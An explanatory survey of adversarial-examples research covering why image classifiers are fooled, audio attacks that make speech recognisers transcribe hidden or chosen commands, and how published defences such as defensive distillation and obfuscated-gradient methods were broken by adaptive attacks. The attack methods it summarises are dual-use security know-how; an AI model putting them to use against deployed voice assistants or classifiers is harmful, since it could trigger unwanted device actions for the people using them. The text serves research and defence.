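Tanay and Griffin doubt that the sum of many small changes is enough to explain adversarial examples. More pixels make ε Σ|wᵢ| larger, but they also make w·x larger if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both SVMs had an error of 2.7%. The perturbation that fooled 99% of test images had an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel for both. The enlarged digits contain hardly any new information, since each new pixel is an average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The experiment therefore shows that a large number of pixels is not enough to cause adversarial examples. It leaves open whether the sum matters when a network puts weight on patterns that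 are faint in ordinary images.

They also built two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half. Changing an image from the first class along the SVM's gradient turns the black half grey and then white, so the label changes only when a person would change it too.

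Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the angle at which the boundary between two classes cuts through the data. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel combinations, and a boundary can separate the classes within that part while lying almost parallel to it. Suppose the data vary in two directions, with a variance of 1 in the first and 0.000001 in the second. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction, from 9 degrees to 81, changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, so test accuracy would barely change. But a point one unit from the centre along the first direction is 0.99 from the original boundary and only 0.16 from the tilted one. An attacker can choose a change that points straight at the boundary, which random noise rarely does when there are thousands of dimensions.

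In experiments with SVMs, the tilt was strongest when the penalty on large weights was weak, so Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

### Errors on a sphere, and the data needed to remove them

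Some adversarial examples lie within the data itself, so boundaries that pass close to the data cannot explain all of them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It learned from 50 million random points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient attack then moved each point along its own sphere, so that every altered point still belonged to its class. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

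On such a sphere, one coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, from zero. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on the 1% of points with the largest first coordinate. That region starts where the coordinate reaches about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.1 away from an error. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no other error region of the same size would be further from the average point, and that the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows. In this setting, any classifier with a small but fixed error rate has adversarial examples.

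The researchers also tested whether the same limit could explain adversarial examples for MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A network with that error rate therefore need not have errors so close to the digits, and geometry alone doesn't explain why networks are vulnerable on real images.

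On the spheres, more training data could remove the errors entirely. Gilmer's group trained a simpler network that computes a weighted sum of squares, Σ αᵢzᵢ², and compares it with 1. It classifies every point correctly if each of its 500 coefficients αᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1. After a million training examples, more than 300 coefficients lay outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points, because the deviations cancel at a typical point. An attacker can move a point towards an axis whose coefficient is outside the range, where the deviations no longer cancel. When the group trained the network on 50 million examples, every coefficient fell within the range and no adversarial examples remained.

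*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robustness can need far more examples than accuracy does. In its main model, the points of one class scatter around a centre θ and those of the other around −θ. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can use one labelled example from the first class as its weights w. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small signals add up. For new points of that class, the score w·x averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so nearly every answer is right. But the absolute values of the weights add up to about 41,000, so an attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.5 can lower the score by half that sum, about 20,000, as in the linear account. This reverses almost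 every answer. If w is instead the average of 100 examples, most of the noise in the weights cancels, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,000.

In general, any learning method in this model needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d to be robust, where d is the number of coordinates, even though one example is enough for accuracy. The proof uses only one perturbation per class, so the same perturbation can fool many different classifiers trained on too few examples. This may be another reason adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

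Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. A network they trained on adversarial examples could fit the whole training set even under attack, but it correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of image. Robustness is much easier to learn on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white, and rounding them to one or the other removes most small perturbations.

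### Patterns that predict but are easy to reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks put weight on fragile patterns because these patterns help with classification. A shortage of data does not explain why networks use them at all. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label y is 1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful when the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not under attack.

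A small example shows why training would favour such features. Suppose a classifier uses two independent numbers about each image. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first number alone gives 84% accuracy, and the second alone gives 98%. The best classifier multiplies each number by its average for cats divided by its variance. The resulting score is x₁ + 40x₂, which gives 99% accuracy. An average cat scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the second number by 0.2 reduces the score to 1 − 4 = −3, so the cat is classified as a dog, whereas lowering the first by 0.2 still leaves a score of 4.8. A classifier that ignored the second number would resist this attack much better but would be 15 percentage points less accurate.

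To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas's group altered CIFAR-10 training images until an ordinary network assigned them to a different class, then labelled them as that class. The changes had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, or about two brightness levels per value, so the resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. The group trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. When they chose the new labels at random, the network's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. On nine broad groups of ImageNet categories, such as dogs and birds, the new network's accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for one trained on the original images.

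In a second version, each image received the label of the class after its own. A network that learned from the visible objects would be wrong on nearly every test image. The new network's accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet groups, so it must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary images. This is the strongest evidence that adversarial perturbations can contain more than noise or the results of overfitting.

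The group also tried to remove the non-robust features. They took an adversarially trained network, rebuilt each training image to produce nearly the same outputs in that network's last hidden layer as the original, and trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. The table gives the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images in per cent, without attacks and with attacks of two sizes.

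| Training | No attack | L2 norm 0.25 | L2 norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

Changing only the training images made a network with ordinary training much more robust, though far less so than adversarial training did. The vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as on the network and the training method.

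Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The researchers trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a single network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but the pattern matches what the explanation predicts.

The journal *Distill* published replies from several groups in 2019. Gabriel Goh measured how much the visible objects could still have helped in the version with random labels, and found a small effect. He also pointed out that the definition of a non-robust feature covers a mixture of a robust feature and a useless one. Ilyas and colleagues answered that a network could not have learned from the relabelled images if the perturbations had contained only such mixtures. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples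 that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas's group accepted that these examples do not use predictive features, and claimed only that such features are one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Buckner concludes that the sceptics failed to refute the experiments and instead replicated and extended them. This is a fair description of the experiments, but Nakkiran's examples contradict the paper's title if one reads it as covering every adversarial example.

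### Features of the world or artefacts of the network?

A feature can help with prediction without being a property of the object in the picture. Buckner argues that participants in the debate have been too quick to sort patterns into signal and noise, and that they should consider a third possibility, artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It reliably indicates where the light came from, but light interacting with the lens produces it, and nothing in the scene has its shape.

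His closest parallel comes from signal processing. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps between two values, but the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't eliminate it. The overshoot accurately indicates where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal there. Non-robust features may similarly arise from the way a network processes images. They would then be neither random errors nor properties a scientist would want to attribute to cats or pandas.

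Buckner does not claim that these features are artefacts. Many birds see real colour differences that people cannot, so a pattern isn't necessarily an artefact just because people can't see it. He proposes looking for the same feature with many different methods, because an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others. Transfer between network designs is limited evidence of this kind, because the networks in the 2019 experiments all learned to predict labels through similar training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also examines whether features extracted from networks trained on labels are real and useful.

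### Which explanations fit together?

The example with two numbers combines several of the explanations. The second number has a low variance, so giving it a weight of 40 tilts the boundary towards a direction in which the data hardly vary, as Tanay and Griffin describe. Because the weight is large, a small change to this number changes the score a lot, as in the linear account. The classifier uses this weight because the second number predicts the label. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilts that improve accuracy from tilts that only overfit, and the first kind fits easily with the explanation based on predictive features. The relabelling experiments are evidence against overfitting as the main cause, since a pattern that occurs only by accident in the training set would not help on new images.

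Non-robust features would also help explain why robust training needs more data. Ilyas and colleagues point out that robust training has to discard these features, which leaves less information in each image to learn from. They criticize the linear account on the grounds that some adversarial examples depend on the curvature of the network's function, and that less linear networks have not proved more robust. Linearity is therefore not the whole cause, though it still describes how most small attacks work well.

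Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, add that many images are close to a boundary because their two highest scores are almost tied. They measured how much accuracy networks lost as the perturbation size ε grew from very small values. With the fast gradient sign method, the loss was roughly proportional to ε in every model they tried, including linear classifiers and large ImageNet networks. This would be expected if narrow gaps between the top two scores are about as common as slightly wider ones, because doubling ε would then change the prediction for about twice as many images. A network that had memorised randomly shuffled MNIST labels showed the same pattern on its training images. It had no generally predictive features to learn, so a network can be vulnerable without them.

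*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) divides adversarial examples into two groups. Some use predictive but non-robust features, and others, which it calls "adversarial bugs", exploit blind spots of one set of weights. The difference matters to an attacker who cannot see the target network. An attack that uses non-robust features is likely to work on other networks that have learned the same features. Attacks like Nakkiran's, which exploit blind spots, may work only on the network they were made for.

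## Were speech recognisers vulnerable too?

Speech recognisers were vulnerable too, but researchers showed this years later. Szegedy's group reported its altered photographs in December 2013. A similar attack on a deep speech recogniser followed in July 2017, and in January 2018 two researchers made a recogniser output any sentence they chose. These attacks were more fragile than those on images. They usually failed when the altered recording was played through a loudspeaker, and a recording made for one recogniser rarely produced the chosen sentence in another.

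### Why speech was harder to attack

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, and any wrong label counts as a failure. A speech recogniser outputs a sequence of letters, so the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Many wrong answers are also useless to an attacker. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of "test sentence" becoming the misspelled "test sentense". Most researchers have therefore studied targeted attacks, which succeed only if the recogniser outputs text the attacker chose beforehand. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, lists 18 attacks, all but one of them targeted.

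The gradient also has to pass through more steps. Many recognisers first convert the waveform into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short list of numbers for each frame that summarises how much energy the sound has in different frequency bands. Engineers design this step by hand, and an attacker has to work back through it to reach the waveform. In a recurrent network, a change to one frame affects how the network processes later ones, so the attacker has to adjust the whole recording at once. The gradient can vanish or explode along the way, as it can in training.

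Measuring the size of a change is also harder. Whether people hear an added sound depends on its frequency and on what else is playing, but the usual norms reflect neither. Abdullah and colleagues point out that a perturbation with a small L2 norm can still sound jarring.

### Noise that a phone understands

The first of the main studies, *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016), described sounds that a device would obey but a person would not understand. Listeners could hear the sounds clearly but would ideally take them for noise. The study did not address whether small changes to audio could fool a recogniser.

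In one experiment, the researchers had no access to the recogniser's inner workings. They converted spoken commands into MFCCs and back into sound, which removes details that people use and the recogniser does not. They then played the results from about three metres away to two smartphones running Google Now, with background noise in the room. Paid online workers transcribed the same commands. The table shows the percentage of commands that the phones recognised and the percentage that the workers understood.

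| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90 | 95 | 89 | 22 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75 | 45 | 69 | 24 |
| "Call 911" | 90 | 40 | 87 | 94 |

The attack worked well for "OK Google" but failed for "Call 911", which people recognised better than the phones did. The researchers had judged the distorted "Call 911" unintelligible, and they blame the failure partly on the difficulty of judging intelligibility when you already know the words.

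In a second experiment, the researchers used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, to design the commands. Sphinx at first failed to recognise them over a loudspeaker, although phones had picked up the first set of commands without special preparation. The researchers had to include the loudspeaker and microphone in their search for sounds that Sphinx would recognise, which took 32 hours for one command. Sphinx then recognised that command 82 of the 100 times it was played from half a metre away in a quiet room. People made 377 attempts to transcribe such commands and captured the meaning once.

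Sphinx uses Gaussian mixtures and a hidden Markov model, with no neural network. The experiment therefore shows that human and machine hearing already differed before deep learning. It did not test whether a slight change to an ordinary recording could make a deep network transcribe it wrongly.

### Raising the word error rate

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, tested this on a network modelled on Deep Speech 2, with two convolutional and seven bidirectional LSTM layers. They wanted to raise the word error rate itself, which gives the attacker no slope to follow. Their loss, Houdini, multiplies the error rate by a quantity that changes smoothly:

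P(score of correct transcript − score of wrong transcript < γ) × word error rate of the wrong transcript,

where γ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose half the words in the wrong transcript are wrong. If the correct transcript's score leads by 1, the probability is 0.16 and the loss is 0.08. With equal scores the loss is 0.25, and if the wrong transcript leads by 1, it is 0.42. The attacker can therefore tell whether a change to the recording helps, even before the transcript changes.

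The network had a word error rate of 12% on ordinary audiobook recordings. At the smallest perturbation tested, an attack using the CTC loss raised the rate to 20%, and one using Houdini raised it to 2.3 times that. In a listening test, about 100 people heard an original recording and its altered version, then one of the two again, and had to identify which it was. They were right 53.73% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Cisse and colleagues conclude that the difference is not statistically significant. But at least nine people judged each of 100 samples, and guessing on 900 independent trials would usually give a result within about 3.3 points of 50%. The listeners' score is slightly outside that range, so it would be safer to call the recordings "barely distinguishable". Cisse and colleagues don't specify how large the perturbations in the listening test were.

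Attempts to make the network produce a specific wrong transcript were much less successful. When the target was "a green thank saint frenzier", which sounds somewhat like the original sentence, the network produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the original, the network made errors that did not resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder for speech than for the image tasks they had tried.

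### Any sentence from any recording

Six months later, Carlini and Wagner overcame this difficulty for Mozilla's open-source version of Deep Speech, which has the LSTM layers that Baidu's original left out. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and chose ten false transcripts for each. In every case, the attack made the system output the chosen transcript letter for letter.

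The CTC loss provided the gradient, since it can be computed for the attacker's text as easily as for the true one. In the earlier two-frame example, the network gave "a" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, so the empty transcript had a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and a loss of 1.61. Lowering both probabilities of "a" to 0.2 would raise the empty transcript's probability to 0.64 and reduce its loss to 0.45. Because the MFCC step is differentiable too, the gradient of this loss can be computed for each of the 16,000 numbers in a second of sound.

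The rest of the method follows the 2013 attack on images, but it uses the CTC loss instead of the classifier's loss and sets a limit on loudness that becomes stricter as the search succeeds. Each example took about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes each when the researchers made ten at once.

They measured loudness in decibels, comparing the largest value in the perturbation with the largest in the recording. A ratio of r corresponds to 20 log₁₀ r decibels, so a negative number means that the perturbation is quieter. The average was −31 dB, which makes its peak about a thirty-fifth as high as that of the speech. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. In 95% of cases, the figure lay between −15 and −45 dB, or between about 18% and 0.6% of the recording's peak. Other versions of the attack needed different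 amounts:

| What the attack did | Mean perturbation, dB | Peak, % of the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Turned speech into a chosen sentence | −31 | 2.8 |
| The same, against a simpler decoder only | −38 | 1.3 |
| Turned classical music into a chosen sentence | −20 | 10 |
| Produced 50 characters per second | −18 | 13 |
| Made the network transcribe nothing | below −45 | under 0.6 |

The −38 dB came from a second loss function. The CTC loss keeps strengthening letters that are already right, which wastes some of the perturbation, while the second loss stops strengthening a letter once it has the highest probability in its frame. The resulting recordings produced the target transcription only with a decoder that takes the most probable symbol in every frame. With a beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match the target exactly.

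### Hiding the change under the speech

A perturbation at −31 dB is quiet, but people can hear it. In a later listening study, 66% of answers reported noise in Carlini and Wagner's recordings, compared with 19% for unaltered ones. A limit on the perturbation's largest value allows the same amount of added sound throughout the recording, including the pauses between words, where no speech covers it.

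Psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound, offers a better measure. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression also uses. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used masking to hide attacks on a hybrid recogniser. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) then used it against Lingvo, an end-to-end recogniser with attention.

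For each short stretch of sound, they calculated a masking threshold θ at every frequency k, below which the original speech should hide an added sound. If p(k) is the perturbation's level at that frequency, the penalty is the average over all frequencies of

max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

If the threshold is 40 dB at one frequency and 10 dB at another, a 35 dB perturbation has a penalty of 0 at the first and 25 at the second. The attack can therefore add a fairly strong sound where the speech covers it and almost none elsewhere.

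The attack succeeded on all 1,000 audiobook recordings, each with a full sentence as its target. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without a mistake, so it reproduced the attacker's sentences more reliably than the speakers' own. Listeners now reported noise in only 23% of their answers, not significantly more than the 19% for unaltered recordings. They could still detect a difference when they compared recordings directly. They called an original and its altered version identical 76% of the time, against 85% for two copies of the same recording, and judged the original more natural than the altered version in 66% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

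### Through the air

All of these success rates for Deep Speech and Lingvo come from feeding the altered file directly to the network. Carlini and Wagner's recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a microphone. Random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech also removed the effect. The researchers could make examples that survived such noise by raising the perturbation by about 10 dB, which roughly triples its amplitude, and examples that survived MP3 compression by raising it by 15 dB.

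Echoes are a larger obstacle, because a room adds delayed copies of the sound that depend on its shape and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. Qin and colleagues trained their perturbations on 1,000 randomly generated simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others. The table gives the success rates and the share of answers that reported noise, both in per cent. The last column gives results for unaltered recordings in the same listening study.

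| Attack | Success as a file | Success in simulated rooms | Noise reported | Noise reported, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 100 | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| With masking | 100 | 0 | 23 | 19 |
| Made for rooms | not given | 63 | 100 | 6 |
| Made for rooms, with masking | not given | 50 | 83 | 6 |

Qin and colleagues could achieve each goal separately but not both together. Their examples that worked in simulated rooms were plainly audible, and they acknowledge that these did not fully work in real rooms. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, later built masking and simulated echoes into the search from the start, and tested the results over the air and with listeners.

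A few other attacks did work across a real room. According to Abdullah and colleagues, CommanderSong, which hides commands in songs, worked from about 1.5 metres, and another attack worked from half a metre. Qin and colleagues note that the half-metre attack was effective for phrases of two or three words and that one of its perturbations was louder than the original audio. Devil's Whisper worked on commercial devices from up to two metres away without access to their weights, but it needed about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours. Commands sent by ultrasound or laser can be silent, and laser commands can work from 110 metres away. However, these attacks exploit the microphone, so they do not show whether the neural networks are vulnerable.

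### From one recogniser to another

An attacker usually can't see a commercial recogniser's weights, so they have to make recordings that fool another network and hope these fool the commercial one too. Early evidence suggested that such attacks could transfer, as they did for images. Cisse and colleagues made recordings to fool their own network, then played them to Google Voice on a phone. It transcribed "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". But they reported only a few examples, and they counted any bad transcript as a success.

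Abdullah and colleagues found that targeted adversarial examples almost never transferred between speech recognisers, even those with the same design, training data, settings and random starting weights. They attribute this to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics cards carry out the training, which lead to different decision boundaries. The one partial exception they discuss is CommanderSong, whose examples for the open-source recogniser Kaldi also fooled a recogniser from the Chinese company iFlytek, possibly because iFlytek's was a modified version of Kaldi. The same examples failed on DeepSpeech.

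In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tried to find out why. They first removed parts of DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whichever part they removed. They then built a very small recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine and trained five copies. Changing one thing at a time, they measured how often one copy's adversarial examples produced the same chosen word in the others.

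| Version of the small recogniser | Targeted transfer, % |
|---|---|
| Original | 42 |
| Images of digits in place of recordings | 19 |
| Learned layers in place of MFCCs | 60 |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88 |
| One label for the whole recording | 99 |
| Larger vocabulary | 19 |
| Longer sequences of words | 4 |

Adversarial recordings transferred better than images did in the same pipeline, so sound itself was not the obstacle. The largest effects came from the output. Nearly every example transferred when each recording had a single label, as in image classification, but almost none did when the output was several words. A sequence gives the second recogniser more chances to get something wrong, and one wrong letter can spoil a targeted attack. It is uncertain how far the individual percentages apply to full-size recognisers, because the small one had only about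 250,000 weights.

Later research found that some speech recognisers lack this resistance. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* report successful targeted transfer between self-supervised recognisers, which first learn from recordings without transcripts. The most accurate open recognisers of 2026 also use attention where Deep Speech used recurrence. If recurrence helped protect the older systems, as the experiment with digits suggests, their near-zero transfer rates may not hold for current ones.

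### How the speech evidence differs from the image evidence

The near-zero transfer rates for speech are not directly comparable with the rates that Szegedy's group measured on digits. That group counted any wrong label as a success, so its 43% error on enlarged examples from another network includes all misclassifications. The speech tests required a second recogniser to output the same false sentence, which is harder to achieve. Houdini's examples on Google Voice are closer to the image experiments, but the paper reports no success rate for them.

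Image attacks also crossed into the physical world sooner. By 2016, researchers had shown that a classifier could misclassify a photograph of an adversarial image. Qin and colleagues point out that this required more than 16 times as much distortion as attacking the image file directly, and that nobody had yet made a physical attack that was completely imperceptible. Image attacks therefore involve a similar trade-off between hiding a change and making it survive being photographed, though they had progressed further than attacks on speech.

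The linear explanation for adversarial examples fits speech less well. Carlini and Wagner tried changing the audio in a single step along the sign of the gradient. As the step grew, the loss for their target sentence at first fell faster than it did in the direction of a known adversarial example, but it levelled off long before the network output the sentence. A single step was enough to cause some error in a transcript, but producing a chosen transcript took thousands of small steps, with a new gradient for each.

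The evidence for speech covers fewer kinds of network than the evidence for images. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that most studies tested the same few baseline systems, such as Deep Speech 2, years after the field had moved on to transformers and self-supervised training.

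## Why did surviving known attacks not show that a network was robust?

An attack is a search for an input that makes a network fail, and a network is robust only if no such input exists. When an attack fails, there may still be inputs that its search missed. From 2015 on, researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples and reported that known attacks failed on them. Others then broke most of these defences with attacks designed specifically to defeat them. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against itself, has lasted, though it gives only partial protection.

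### How an attack can fail on a fragile network

Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a proof gives a lower bound on a network's robustness and a successful attack gives an upper bound. An attack that finds no adversarial example gives neither bound.

A small change to a network can stop gradient attacks without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose a network chooses between two labels and scores the right one 2 points higher. Softmax then gives the wrong label a probability of 0.12, and an attacker can use the gradient of the loss to raise it. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every image's label unchanged, so every adversarial example still works. But the lead is now 200 points, and the wrong label's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also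 becomes zero, so it no longer shows the attacker how to change the image. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can restore the gradient by dividing the scores by 100.

### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation had much the same effect, although its inventors thought it made networks smoother. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a first network with a modified softmax,

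pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T),

where a high temperature T makes the probabilities more even. They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first network's probabilities instead of the original labels. A badly written 7 might have the label "0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 1", so the second network is under less pressure to be certain. In use, the second network runs at T = 1.

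To test the defence, the group tried to make the network assign each of 100 test images to each of the nine other classes. They used a saliency-map attack, which makes large changes to a few input values, in this case at most 112. On MNIST, the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary network and in 0.45% against one distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation shrank the gradients that attackers use by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which the group took as a sign that the network was less sensitive to changes in its input.

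In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that defensive distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. That same month, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence with a slightly modified standard attack, described in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The attack produced the label they wanted for 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their main modification was to shrink the network's scores before they entered softmax.

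Shrinking the scores works because distillation makes them larger. During training at T = 100, softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to make its scores about 100 times larger. When Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the scores for each image, the average was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. After training, softmax no longer divides the scores by 100, so the probabilities and gradients round off as in the example with two labels. This rounding made the gradients tiny, so their size did not show that adversarial examples were further away.

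Carlini and Wagner's longer paper introduced three attacks that work on the scores directly. To reach a target label t, their L2 attack keeps the perturbation small while minimising

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ),

where the Zᵢ are the scores before softmax. This function falls steadily as the target catches up with the leading label, however large the scores are. The constant κ sets how far the target should lead before the attack stops trying to raise it. The other two attacks limit the L-infinity norm and the number of changed pixels. All three succeeded on every image they tried, for distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks alike.

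With distillation, some of the attacks needed larger changes. For randomly chosen targets, the average L2 norm of the change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the norm nearly doubled. But a norm of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values still changes each value by less than three brightness levels.

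Carlini and Wagner also repeated the original experiment at different temperatures. The saliency-map attack again failed more often as the temperature rose, but the distance at which their own L2 attack succeeded on MNIST was almost unrelated to the temperature. An attacker didn't need the distilled network's gradients, because with κ at 40, the examples they made for an ordinary network all fooled the distilled one. The fast gradient sign method still failed after they rescaled the scores, and this remained unexplained. An attack can evidently fail for unknown reasons on a network that other attacks defeat every time.

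*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks that defeated several combinations of defences with only small changes to the input, and finds that the combinations were not much more resistant than the individual defences.

### Seven defences that hid the gradient

By 2018, researchers usually tested new defences against strong attacks that take many gradient steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine argued for robustness in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's weights and the defence, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence leaves an attacker without a useful gradient to follow. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely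 and one partly.

Some of these defences contain an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 flips a digit, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the image forward through the real encoding but computed the gradient as if each jump were a gradual ramp. For defences that clean up an image before classifying it, they computed the gradient as if the cleaning returned the image unchanged, which is roughly true. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

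Other defences use randomness, so a gradient computed once may work for only one random draw. The attackers averaged the gradient over many draws. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off neurons. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging made such an attack practical, and the network's accuracy fell to zero.

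The table compares the accuracy under attack that the designers of four defences reported with the accuracy under the new attacks, in per cent.

| Defence | Images | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
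| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more natural ones | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy under attack. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the attackers could not disprove either paper's claims.

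The problem with thermometer encoding was visible in the original results. With adversarial training, the encoded network was 80% accurate against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% accurate against examples made for a different network. An attacker with full access can use those examples too, so a white-box attack that fools the network less often must be missing some adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as random sampling that finds errors where gradient attacks find none, or an attack that still fails when it can change the image without limit. These checks can expose a weak attack, but a defence that passes them may still have adversarial examples.

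### Thirteen more, after better testing

One response to these failures was to demand adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of recommendations, was one of several efforts to improve testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that hardly any defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network.

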